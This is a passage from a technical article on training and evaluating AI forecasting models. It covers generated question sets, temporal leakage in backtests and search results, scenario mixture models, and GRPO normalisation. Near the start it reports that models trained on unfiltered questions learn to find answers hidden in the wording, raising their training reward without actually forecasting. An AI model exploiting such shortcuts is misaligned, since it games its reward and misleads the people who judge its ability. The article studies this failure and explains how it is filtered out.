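To find out how much this mattered, they trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on three versions of the data with identical settings. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made its forecasts worse. Training on 30,000 questions after removing the giveaways improved them, and training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter improved them more. Those 10,000 all came from *Forbes*, so the choice of articles may account for some of the extra improvement.

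The likely explanation is that the model learned to look for the answer in the question, which earns a high reward during training but is useless when the question doesn't contain the answer. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version of the same work, says that models learn shortcuts from unfiltered questions. The training reward doesn't reveal the problem, because it goes up whether the model is forecasting or finding the answer in the question. The damage shows only on separate questions that don't have this flaw. A simpler test is to give a model the question without any news and see how well it does. It can get some answers right just by knowing that most proposed events don't happen, but a score far above what such general knowledge would earn suggests that the wording contains clues.

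### Mantic's two training sets

Thinking Machines' March post says that Mantic generated its roughly 10,000 yes-or-no questions, which run from August 2024 to December 2025, by a method similar to those of Bosse and Turtel. The post gives no error rate for the answers. If they were as accurate as those from Bosse and colleagues' system, about 500 of the questions had wrong answers or should have been annulled.

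For the November work, Mantic generated a pool of 45,000 questions, more than eleven times as many as remained from the public sites after filtering. Most were quantitative, like the one about vessels in the Persian Gulf. The answer to that question is the figure that Japan's Foreign Ministry had "most recently reported" by the deadline, so the question can be resolved even if the ministry publishes no figure that day.

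Numerical questions avoid some of the problems of yes-or-no questions. Vessels can be counted whether the situation improves or gets worse, so the question writer can't favour events that happened. The writer also doesn't have to choose a threshold. A model could infer from "Will at least 40 vessels remain?" that the answer is somewhere near 40, but "How many vessels will remain?" gives no such clue. Asking for numbers also reduces the reward for lucky guesses. Chandak and colleagues note that a model has a good chance of getting a yes-or-no question right even when its reasoning is wrong. They asked for names instead, while Mantic asked for a probability distribution over numbers.

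The subjects of the questions still depend on the news. A foreign ministry is unlikely to publish regular counts of ships in a gulf unless something has gone wrong there. A generator working from news reports about a crisis will produce questions about it, and few about places where a crisis might have started but didn't.

### Do the gains carry over to public questions?

A model could get better at generated questions just by learning the patterns of the program that wrote them. The best check is to test it on questions from other sources, which Mantic did both times. The March model trained only on generated questions, but its seven-point gain was on questions from a Metaculus contest. In the November training, scores rose on generated questions that Mantic had held back and on public questions from Metaculus, Polymarket and Kalshi.

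Turtel and colleagues found the same with a larger Qwen model. Training on 5,120 generated questions lowered its Brier score from 0.243 to 0.198 on new generated questions, and from 0.247 to 0.179 on 293 questions that people had written for Metaculus. The larger improvement on the Metaculus questions is reassuring, but the model started out barely better than answering 50% to everything. If about 30% of the 293 resolved yes, as is usual on Metaculus, answering 30% to everything would have scored 0.21. More than half of the improvement could therefore have come from learning that most of the events asked about don't happen, and the rest must have come from telling likely events from unlikely ones.

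The form of the training questions limits which other questions a model gets better at. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 questions that required a name or other short answer. It got better at new questions of that kind but not at yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Training on 20,000 yes-or-no questions had roughly the opposite effect, and training on an even mixture improved performance on both. Mantic compared its November agent with Fable 5.2 using only numerical questions, the kind that made up most of the training pool. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the agent improved at yes-or-no questions.

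## Keeping later information out of training and testing

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the answers, but this is slow. Developers who change a forecasting program today may not learn for months whether the change helped, according to FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026), and they can't rerun last season's contest with the old version to compare.

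Developers rely on backtests, which test a forecaster on questions that have already been resolved and give it only information from before the prediction time. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, can score a new version of its agent on 1,907 past questions within hours for about $2,000. The danger is leakage, where information from after the prediction time reaches the model in training or testing. This information can come from the text the model learned from, the pages it searches, the choice of questions, or training questions that are later than the test questions.

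### Why a partial leak matters

A leak can distort a score without revealing the answer. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) treat a leak as moving a forecast part of the way from its leak-free value to the outcome. If the leak closes a fraction w of that gap, the remaining error is 1 − w times the leak-free error. The Brier score squares the error, so it falls to (1 − w)² times its leak-free value.

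If a forecaster without leaked information gives an event a 40% chance and it happens, the Brier score is 0.36. A leak that closes half the gap between the forecast and the outcome raises the forecast to 70% and cuts the score to 0.09. That reduction is three-quarters of the full improvement that knowing the answer would bring. A leak that closes 30% of the gap brings about half the full improvement. The gain is largest when the outcome is surprising, because the forecast without the leak would have been far off. This simple model leaves out leaks that mislead the forecaster.

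### Text from after the cutoff

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff to warn users about out-of-date answers, but a model may still know about later events. The cutoff may cover only the main body of training text, and not the conversations and ratings that developers use to refine the model afterwards.

Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when President Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, the model said it knew of no such meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* reports that the company has never seen later refinement leak outcomes in its own tests.

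Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or testing only on events after the model's release. Either would have been difficult for Mantic in November, when it had only ten weeks of questions.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a good substitute for keeping later information out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 resolved Metaculus questions, with instructions to use only knowledge from before a given date. The models did not do equally well on questions resolved before and after their training cutoffs, as they would have if the instructions had worked.

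However, that comparison can't confirm a leak when scores are higher on older questions, or rule one out when scores are similar. Models know most about the period just before their cutoff, and this knowledge gradually becomes outdated, so they can do better on older questions without a leak. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised any of the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions.

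Zhang and Stadie suggest checking for memorised answers by looking for a sudden drop in accuracy at the model's cutoff, since stale knowledge alone would lower accuracy gradually. Another option is to compare the model with one whose cutoff is too early for it to have memorised the answers. A more radical solution is to train a model from scratch on only old text, but *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) notes that such models are still small.

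### Search results from the future

Even if a model didn't learn the answer to a question in training, it can still find it through web search. Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict a search to pages from before a certain date, and many backtests have relied on this. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, setting the limit at the day each question opened. On Google, at least one page contained major later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one gave the answer outright for 41%. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

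Most of the leaks came from ordinary features of web pages. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article about North Korea appeared beside a link to a story about a launch in December 2023. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the dates printed on pages isn't enough to prevent leaks. Omissions can also leak information. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

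El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using gpt-oss-120b, the model that Mantic trained in March. On 93 questions from 2025, its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages containing major leaks. A page had given away the answer to each of these questions, so the average effect across a whole backtest would be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked, and it agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample. Leaks were less common for recent questions. About 46% of the Google results for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

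The order of search results can leak information even if every page is authentic. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about American politics, although the date wasn't strongly associated with politics until the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A search for Wuhan limited to the period before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Today's search engines rank old pages partly by what later turned out to be important. Ranking pages with older software or by simple word counts would avoid this, but the results would probably be less useful.

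### Questions that could have resolved only one way

Backtests use questions that have already resolved, and the fact that a question has resolved can reveal its answer. Suppose somebody asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the question could appear in a backtest run in 2025. But she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the question could not have resolved yes by the time of the backtest. A model given the date of the backtest could therefore infer that the answer must be no.

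Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset by Halawi and colleagues, and at least 10% in one by Tao and colleagues, had resolved early in this way. Questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?", which Mantic used in March, are especially vulnerable because they can normally resolve only as yes before the deadline. The remedy is to include a question only if its deadline has passed, whichever way it resolved.

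### A backtest with a frozen archive

In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) tried to keep later information out of both the model's memory and its search results. They tested nine models, all older than the test questions, and let them search a fixed copy of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026. The database uses exact timestamps to remove anything written at or after the prediction time from every search, so the test doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

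Earlier research had found that searching improves forecasts, but leaks might have explained the result. In *Hindcast*, search still improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, with the largest improvement from 0.234 to 0.179. Search helped most with sports questions and hurt most with entertainment questions, nearly all of which were about whether a song would reach number one. Most songs don't, and models without search usually predicted correctly that a song wouldn't. Models that read fans' excited posts often changed their answer to yes.

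The choice of questions still relied partly on hindsight. To make sure that Reddit had discussed each event, Ye and colleagues had a language model rate how strongly earlier posts supported the actual outcome, and kept only the questions with strong evidence. This probably favoured questions where Reddit posts pointed to the right answer, so searching may help less on questions chosen without knowing the outcome. *Hindcast* also doesn't measure how much the models would have gained from an ordinary search that leaks later information.

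### Mantic's dated copies

Mantic's research tools return point-in-time data, meaning data exactly as it was available on a given past date. According to Thinking Machines' November post, Mantic continuously collects news, economic time series and Wikipedia articles from outside services and stores them in its own databases.

The copies also make training fast enough to be practical. Outside services limit how many requests a customer can make, and under those limits the November run would have taken about nine years.

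Mantic keeps a copy of Wikipedia's complete revision history, 1.32 terabytes of text, so that its agent can search the encyclopedia by meaning as it stood on any past day. Wikipedia's public service can return old versions of an article, but it can search only the current encyclopedia. A program looking for background on a 2025 crisis might therefore find an article written after the crisis was over. The public service also returns only one old page per request, while Mantic's agent can read a batch of them at once. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells access to Wikipedia's data, confirms that Mantic uses its service.

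Economic data need similar treatment because figures are often revised after they are published. Paleka and colleagues give the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer report the original values. A forecaster tested on Enron's prospects as of 2000 would have an unfair advantage if it could see the corrected earnings.

Some risks remain even with dated copies. Search by meaning uses a language model to measure how closely texts are related. If that model was trained on later text, later events could influence how it ranks old pages, as they do with Google. Continuous collection also gives a reliable record only from the day it starts, so the reliability of earlier articles depends on the archives they came from.

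While a question is still open, FutureSearch's agents save 10,000 to 20,000 web pages about it, and later backtests can search only those pages. The saved pages can't contain edits made after the event. But for training, this method is less practical than one large archive that serves every question. At 10,000 pages each, Mantic's 45,000 training questions would need 450 million pages, and Mantic would have had to write every question before its answer was known.

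### Separating training and test questions by date

Information can also leak from one question to another. A model trained on the result of an election has an advantage on a test question about who will win a party's primary for that election. Thinking Machines' public forecasting recipe for Tinker prevents this by splitting its 869 prediction-market events at 20 October 2025.

| Timing of the event | Use | Events |
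|---|---|---|
| All its markets closed before 20 October | Training | 613 |
| First recorded on or after 20 October | Validation (testing during training) | 207 |
| Open across that date | Dropped | 49 |

The 49 events in the last row would cause a leak in either the training set or the validation set. For example, if an event that opened on 10 October and closed on 5 November were in the training set, the model would learn news from November before being tested on questions asked in late October. If the same event were in the validation set, the model would have to predict its result as of 10 October after training on the results of events that closed over the following ten days.

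The recipe also keeps all the questions about one event on the same side of the split between training and testing. It leaves market prices out of the prompts so the model can't simply copy the traders' forecast.

By default, the recipe trains Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, with a reward of one minus the Brier score. Its average reward on the validation questions rose from 0.800 to 0.829. However, the split cannot protect against answers in the model's original training text. The recipe assumes that this text ends in early 2025, based on reports of the model's own answers about its cutoff. Alibaba has not confirmed that date. If the text runs to late 2025, the model could have memorised answers on both sides of the split.

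Similar leaks can occur within the training set, where a model may answer one practice question by remembering the result of another. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but Paleka and colleagues point out that the model will then always have just learned about the events leading up to each question, so it practices forecasting only the near future.

### The overlap in Mantic's March test

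In Mantic's March test, the training questions ran to December 2025, but the test questions came from a Metaculus contest held in the second quarter of that year. Some of the training questions were therefore about events up to six months after the contest ended. Under the Tinker recipe's rule for splitting questions, Mantic could have trained only on questions that had resolved before the contest began.

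Suppose a test question written in May is whether a finance minister will resign before July 2025, and a training question written in September is whether the same minister will resign before December. The training question implies that the minister was still in office in September, and so probably hadn't resigned by July. The research stored with that question might include this fact explicitly. The model's reasoning often repeats facts from its prompts, and rewarding that reasoning makes the model more likely to produce those facts again, even though reinforcement learning doesn't teach it to reproduce the prompts themselves.

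The model could also have learned broader lessons about 2025 that a forecaster working in April of that year couldn't have known, such as how often governments carried out their threats to impose tariffs. These leaks would be partial, but Zhang and Stadie's arithmetic shows that even partial leaks can improve a score considerably.

Other kinds of leak are less of a concern. The original training text of gpt-oss-120b ends before August 2024, so it can't contain the answers. Thinking Machines' March post also describes the test questions as "unseen", which means that Mantic didn't train on them, though it may have trained on different questions about the same events. The post refers readers to a full list of the test questions, but checking for overlaps would require the training questions too. The post doesn't report a version of the model trained only on questions from before the contest.

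The overlap probably doesn't explain the whole seven-point gain. Mantic also trained a version of the model without the research or its special forecasting tools, and that version gained only three points. It could have gotten later information only from the questions and their outcomes, so leaks from that source probably added no more than three points. The main version could have picked up more later information, because the research in its training prompts included news from after the contest.

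The overlap casts more doubt on the claim that the trained model was marginally better than the best general-purpose models, since a leak that added a single point to its score could have produced a lead that small. Mantic could check by retraining the model on questions resolved before April 2025, or by testing the existing model on questions from 2026. The November test avoids the problem if all the training questions had resolved by 15 September 2026, because its prediction times all fall after that date.

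### What backtests can establish

Metaculus doubts backtest-based claims that AI has matched superforecasters. As of May 2026, it thought these studies had not ruled out leaks of later information or luck, and that their results conflicted with those of live contests. One such study, by Phan and colleagues, reported a Brier score of 0.093 for their system on 177 past questions, against 0.095 for a human crowd. The system was ahead only after they applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and the result did not hold up on a different set of questions.

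FutureSearch does most of its development on backtests but treats live contests as the real test. It says backtests rank forecasters in much the same order as live questions do. It also acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses repeatedly. After enough rounds of changes, a version may survive partly because it happens to suit the benchmark's 1,907 questions.

Backtests are useful because they can detect small improvements. FutureSearch found that its agent led the best single-model agent in its comparison by 0.010 on a scale like the Brier score, with a margin of error of about 0.003. Measuring this lead took 1,810 questions that both agents had answered, far more than a contest provides in a season.

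These two positions are compatible, because a leak distorts a comparison less when both forecasters benefit from it. If two versions of an agent use the same tools on the same questions, much of a leak's effect will cancel out when their scores are compared. It doesn't cancel out in a comparison with people who made their forecasts before the event, since only the AI had access to the leak. Even between two models, the effect may not cancel out completely, because training on leaky questions can teach one of them to make better use of leaks.

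## From research to a probability

Mantic's March 2026 system answers a question in two phases. In the research phase, search agents (language models that choose each search based on the results of the last) gather evidence, and the system condenses it into a summary. In the prediction phase, a second model, the predictor, reads the summary, reasons in writing and uses Mantic's tools to describe when the event is likely to happen. The March training changed only the predictor.

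### Earlier two-phase systems

Thinking Machines' March post cites two academic projects as early examples of the design. One, *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), collected questions from forecasting contests and an archive of news articles sorted by date. Its most accurate program on yes-or-no questions found the ten most relevant articles for each question and used a small language model to turn them directly into an answer. The program got 65% right, while the crowd of human forecasters got 92%.

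In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model reason in writing about news articles before giving a probability. Their system broke a question into sub-questions and searched the news for each. An inexpensive model discarded irrelevant articles after reading the title and first 250 words, and summarised the remaining articles. GPT-4 then read the 15 most relevant summaries, argued for and against the event, weighed the arguments and gave a probability. The system averaged several such forecasts and got a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd.

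The models in both projects are long out of date, but one of Halawi and colleagues' findings helps explain Mantic's next step. Their system rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the evidence was decisive, and its accuracy fell furthest below the crowd's on questions where the crowd was nearly certain. Mantic's predictor has to build a probability from parts, rather than finish by writing down a percentage as theirs did.

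### Researching the Venezuela question

People also forecast the March post's Venezuela question on Metaculus, which has a record of the evidence they thought important. The question, *Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?*, drew 357 forecasters and lists 24 considerations, 18 of them marked as making an attack more likely.

Six of those 18 describe American forces moving into the region, including an aircraft carrier group, F-35 jets and B-1B bombers. They are mostly signs of one military build-up, so a forecaster who treated each as new evidence would count the build-up six times. A good research summary would merge them and leave room for other kinds of evidence. One other item is that the CIA had authority to carry out operations. Another, which points the opposite way, is that American forces were concentrating on intercepting drug shipments in international waters.

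The list also includes a 34% forecast from Manifold, another forecasting site. Research can turn up other people's forecasts as well as facts, and a predictor that reads another forecast may simply copy it.

Because the March design separates research from prediction, the predictor cannot go back and look if the agents miss the CIA's authority to act or the summary leaves it out. The November agent can, because it researches and predicts in one rollout. But the March design let Mantic replace the predictor without changing the research, which made it practical to test whether a specially trained model would do better than an off-the-shelf one.

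How well a system researches also depends on its harness, the program around a model that gives it instructions, search and other tools. FutureSearch ran the same models, with the same prompts and past questions, in its own harness and in those supplied by the models' developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.009 better in OpenAI's harness, on a scale like the Brier score, but each forecast cost about four times as much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing significant from switching to Anthropic's harness. At its maximum effort setting it did worse there, because of its results on questions 60 days ahead; at 30 days the two harnesses tied. A forecasting score therefore measures the model and harness together, and a harness may need to change when the model does.

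### Building a probability from scenarios

Mantic's predictor describes when the event will next happen with a mixture model, a weighted combination of probability curves. The predictor chooses the number of curves, their parameters and their weights, which add up to 1. Its instructions are to make each curve represent a different scenario that could lead to the event.

Let F₁(t) be the probability that the event happens within t days if scenario 1 holds, and let w₁ be that scenario's weight. The overall probability is

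F(t) = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + w₃F₃(t) + …

F is called the cumulative distribution function. To answer a question with a deadline, Mantic's tools read off its value at the deadline.

The scenarios and numbers in the following example are invented. The March post does not name the type of curve Mantic uses, so the example uses the simplest, an exponential waiting time, which assumes that the event is equally likely on every day until it happens. If the average wait is m days, the probability that the event happens within t days is 1 − e^(−t/m).

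Suppose the deadline for an attack is 90 days away. In the "imminent" scenario, the White House has decided to strike and is waiting for the right time. In the "pressure" scenario, it prefers threats and sanctions, but an incident could lead to an attack. In the "settlement" scenario, the two governments reach a deal.

| Scenario | Weight | Average wait | Chance within 90 days | Contribution at 90 days | Contribution at 30 days |
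|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent | 0.3 | 60 days | 77.7% | 0.233 | 0.118 |
| Pressure | 0.5 | 600 days | 13.9% | 0.070 | 0.024 |
| Settlement | 0.2 | 10,000 days | 0.9% | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | about 0.30 | about 0.14 |

The predictor's answer is about 30%. The imminent scenario has less than a third of the weight but accounts for more than three-quarters of that probability. With a 30-day deadline, the same curves would give 14%, nearly half the 90-day figure in a third of the time, because an attack in the imminent scenario would probably come early.

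The curves also determine how the forecast should change if nothing happens. After 30 days without an attack, the weight on the imminent scenario falls from 30% to 21%, so the chance of an attack in the next 30 days drops from 14% to 11%. A single exponential curve could not produce this fall, because its daily risk is constant.

A model that has just read about carriers and bombers could write "60%" without considering how an attack would come about or how soon. To get 60% from the curves in the table, it would have to give the imminent scenario a weight of about 74% and divide the rest between the other two as before. That weight implies that the White House has very probably made its decision, and the model can check this against the evidence. The model also has to consider how much of the risk falls after the deadline, and Mantic's tools do the arithmetic.

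It is not known how much the mixture model improves Mantic's forecasts. The March version that gained only three points lacked both the research and these tools, so its result does not show how much each contributes.

### Consistent answers about different deadlines

An event that happens within 30 days has also happened within 90, so its 90-day probability cannot be lower than its 30-day probability. F(t) always obeys this rule, because each curve in the mixture can only rise with time. Similar rules apply to other quantities. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest cannot fall from one year to the next (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023, *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*).

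Language models often break such rules when they answer related questions separately. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for probabilities about stock returns and calculated how much someone could be certain of winning by betting against the answers. One model gave a 40.0% chance of a return between −1 and 0 and a 38.3% chance of one between 0 and 1, but an 81.7% chance of one between −1 and 1. Someone who bet at those odds on each half of the range and against the whole would profit whatever the stock did.

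The model that Mantic trained in March, gpt-oss-120b, was the most consistent of the 15 even without special training. The guaranteed profit from betting against it averaged 0.2% of the amount staked, compared with 20% for the worst model. This suggests it needed a tool that enforces consistency less than most models would. But its answers became considerably less consistent when Andrews and Sarkar added the company's name and a news headline to the prompt, and Mantic's prompts contain far more news than that.

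Consistent forecasts can still be bad. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts itself. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of removing contradictions from the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1. Moving the probabilities to the nearest consistent set eliminated the contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 3%. A small model trained to reconcile the forecasts improved the score by 9% when it could read the reasoning behind each forecast, and by 3% when it could not. Contradictory forecasts often rest on different evidence or assumptions, and most of the benefit seems to come from examining these differences.

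Mantic's mixture model guarantees consistency only among answers read from the same curve. If someone asks about 30 days and 90 days in separate questions, the system researches each question and builds a new mixture for it. The two answers can then conflict, as can two percentages produced without a curve.

### Where the method can fail

The predictor may leave out the scenario that happens. On 24 December 2025, a week before the deadline in the Venezuela question, a CIA drone hit a dock that American officials believed a Venezuelan gang was using. The Intercept (2025), citing a government official, reported that nobody was on the dock and called the strike the first known US attack on Venezuelan territory. The Associated Press (2025), in *CIA behind strike at Venezuelan dock that Trump claims was used by drug smugglers*, attributed the strike to the CIA, citing two anonymous sources.

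Most of the evidence pointed to a large attack, which came on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro. That was three days too late to count. Metaculus still resolved the question as yes, probably because of the dock strike, though it gave no reason on its page. A predictor that considered only invasion and open bombing could have estimated the chances of both correctly and still given too low a probability, because a small covert strike was enough for a yes.

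Adding the missing scenario to the mixture does not necessarily fix this. A mixture assumes that only one of its scenarios holds, but a covert strike and an open attack can both be possible in the same situation. Suppose there is a separate 20% chance of a covert strike within 90 days, independent of the 30% in the example. The chance of at least one attack is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If the predictor instead adds the covert strike as a fourth scenario, with a weight of 0.2 and a 20% chance of attack, and shrinks the other weights to make room, the forecast falls from 30% to 28% even though it now includes another way for an attack to happen. The predictor can avoid this by defining scenarios as complete descriptions of the situation, such as "the White House wants to act but not openly", and including every route to an attack in each curve.

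Scheduled events cause a different problem. One of Halawi and colleagues' questions was whether SpaceX's Starship rocket would lift off before 1 May 2023. SpaceX received its licence on 14 April and planned to launch on the 17th, but a frozen valve delayed the launch until the 20th. An exponential curve starting on 14 April would have given some chance to a launch on the 15th or 16th, when none was planned.

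This can produce large errors when a deadline falls before the scheduled date. Suppose a parliament will vote on a treaty in 60 days and has an 80% chance of approving it. An exponential curve that reaches 80% at day 60 gives a 55% chance of approval by day 30, although the true chance is close to zero. A narrow curve centred on the day of the vote would avoid the error, if Mantic's tools offer one and the predictor knows the date.

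Even with the right scenarios and suitable curves, the weights are guesses. In the Venezuela example, moving 0.1 of the weight from the pressure scenario to the imminent one raises the answer from 30% to 37%. No evidence about the White House's intentions could plausibly show whether a weight should be 0.3 or 0.4, so the calculation can make a forecast look more exact than the judgments behind it.

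Training can correct these judgments only indirectly, because the reward depends only on the probability at the deadline. A single exponential curve with an average wait of 248 days also gives 30% at 90 days, so it would earn the same reward as the three-scenario mixture. But the chance of an attack within a year is 77% under this curve, compared with 53% under the mixture. Training on many questions with different deadlines should reveal a general tendency to expect events too soon or too late, but no single outcome can show which scenario was true.

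Very slow scenarios get the least correction because the Brier score, which Mantic used as the reward in March, barely penalises errors in small probabilities. If the true chance is 0.3%, answering 3% worsens the score by less than 0.001 on average, so the predictor got almost no training signal to distinguish the two.

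## The March 2026 training run

Mantic's March run trained only the predictor, gpt-oss-120b, which forecast from stored research summaries. One common setting in the training method would probably have made the model overconfident.

### From eight forecasts to one update

Mantic used a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training models on mathematics. The model attempts each question eight times, and the attempts differ because it chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. One attempt at the Venezuela question might focus on the aircraft carriers, and another on how rarely the United States attacks other countries.

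Let pᵢ be the probability that rollout i ends with, and let y be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

Rᵢ = −(pᵢ − y)²

The advantage is the reward minus the average reward of the group:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R₈)/8

Subtracting the average removes the luck that all eight rollouts share. When something surprising happens, every forecast in the group scores badly, but the least bad one still gets a positive advantage. Older methods use a second model to estimate the expected reward. Using the group's average instead reduces memory use by about 40%, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025).

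The next step is to turn the advantages into a change in the weights. Let π(o) be the probability that the model, with its current weights, writes the text o in response to the prompt. Its expected reward is the sum of π(o)R(o) over all possible texts. The gradient of that sum, written with the symbol ∇, is the direction in which changing the weights raises the expected reward fastest. Since ∇π(o) equals π(o)∇log π(o), the gradient is

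Σ π(o) R(o) ∇log π(o).

This is an average over texts that the model itself writes, so the training program can estimate it from a sample of rollouts. Using Aᵢ in place of Rᵢ gives the estimate

g = average of Aᵢ ∇log π(oᵢ).

The substitution is valid because the probabilities of all texts add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π(o) zero. Subtracting a constant from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The group average includes the rollout's own reward, so it is not quite a constant, but the only effect is to shrink the expected gradient by an eighth.

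The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a rollout reaches a good forecast through a bad argument, the update makes that argument more likely too. Training can distinguish reasoning that improves forecasts from reasoning that happens to accompany good ones only by comparing many rollouts on many questions.

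Each update used 64 questions, or 512 rollouts, so one pass through the training set would take about 156 updates. Mantic found that larger batches tended to destabilise training. This is a little surprising because averaging over more questions should make the gradient less noisy, and Mantic offers no explanation.

### A group worked through

Suppose an event has a true chance of 25%, and the eight rollouts forecast 10%, 15%, 20% and so on up to 45%. The first two columns of numbers below give each rollout's advantage for the two possible outcomes. The third is their average, weighted 25% and 75%. The last shows what that average would be if the training program also divided each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as the original GRPO does.

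| Forecast | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average | Average with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.271 | +0.079 | −0.009 | +0.51 |
| 15% | −0.184 | +0.066 | +0.004 | +0.50 |
| 20% | −0.101 | +0.049 | +0.011 | +0.42 |
| 25% | −0.024 | +0.026 | +0.014 | +0.27 |
| 30% | +0.049 | −0.001 | +0.011 | +0.06 |
| 35% | +0.116 | −0.034 | +0.004 | −0.22 |
| 40% | +0.179 | −0.071 | −0.009 | −0.57 |
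| 45% | +0.236 | −0.114 | −0.026 | −0.98 |

If the event happens, the 45% rollout gets the largest advantage, and if it doesn't, the 10% rollout does, so the correct forecast of 25% never gets the largest advantage on a single question. But without the division, 25% has the highest average advantage, so training on many such questions moves the model towards it.

The 25% forecast scores better than the 10% forecast by 0.0225 on average, but on any one question it scores either about 0.25 better or about 0.05 worse. It takes about 130 similar questions for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. Distinguishing a 25% forecast from a 20% forecast takes about 1,200. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one of the main obstacles to training forecasters is that outcomes are partly random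 and few events are similar enough to average over. An error such as overrating dramatic news affects the model's forecasts on many subjects, so training can correct it without 1,200 questions about finance ministers. Still, training on 10,000 questions will correct large, general errors much more reliably than small or specialised ones.

### Why dividing by the standard deviation teaches overconfidence

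In mathematics, the division keeps updates about the same size whether a problem is easy or hard. In the forecasting example it makes 10% look better than 25%, by +0.51 to +0.27. The rewards in that group have a standard deviation of 0.167 if the event happens and 0.064 if it doesn't, because low forecasts score much alike when they are right and very differently when they are wrong. Dividing by these numbers inflates the advantages from non-events 2.6 times as much as those from events. The effect is the same as if the event had a chance of

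(0.25/0.167) / (0.25/0.167 + 0.75/0.064) ≈ 11%.

The error then feeds on itself. Let q be the true chance, and suppose the group's forecasts all lie close to some value p. The standard deviation of the rewards is then proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't. The division turns the true odds, q/(1 − q), into

q/(1 − q) × p/(1 − p),

which is the true odds multiplied by the odds the model already gives. If the true odds are 1 to 3 and the model has them right, the division pulls it towards 1 to 9, or 10%. Once it gets there, the pull is towards 1 to 27, which is less than 4%. Only events with a true chance of exactly 50% escape. The model drifts towards 0% for everything less likely than that, and towards 100% for everything more likely.

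Bereket and Leskovec saw this happen in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025). They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability, and trained a very simple model that could answer with any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. With the division, the model ended up predicting 1% for every category below 50% and 99% for every category above. Its expected calibration error was 0.239, against 0.002 for the same method without the division. Both versions put about 75% of the answers on the right side of 50%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

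Bereket and Leskovec repeated the comparison with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to predict whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. They trained both models with the log score. For the Brier score, they only calculated the advantages, which showed the same bias.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier score to train a forecaster on real prediction-market questions, both with and without the division. They reported the results in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, an earlier paper than *Future-as-Label*. With the division, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1, including a 0 for President Trump saying "Ukraine" 20 times at an appearance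 with the French president.

Thinking Machines' March post mentions that Mantic left out the division but gives no reason. These two papers provide a good one. Later forecasting projects, including *AlphaBet* (2026), have also left it out. *AlphaBet* generalises the two papers' result, showing that the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between several possible answers, depending on the question and the model's current probabilities. Another reason to avoid the division is that it gives eight forecasts between 29% and 31% advantages about as large as those of eight forecasts spread from 10% to 45%, even though the closely grouped forecasts contain almost no information about which reasoning was better.

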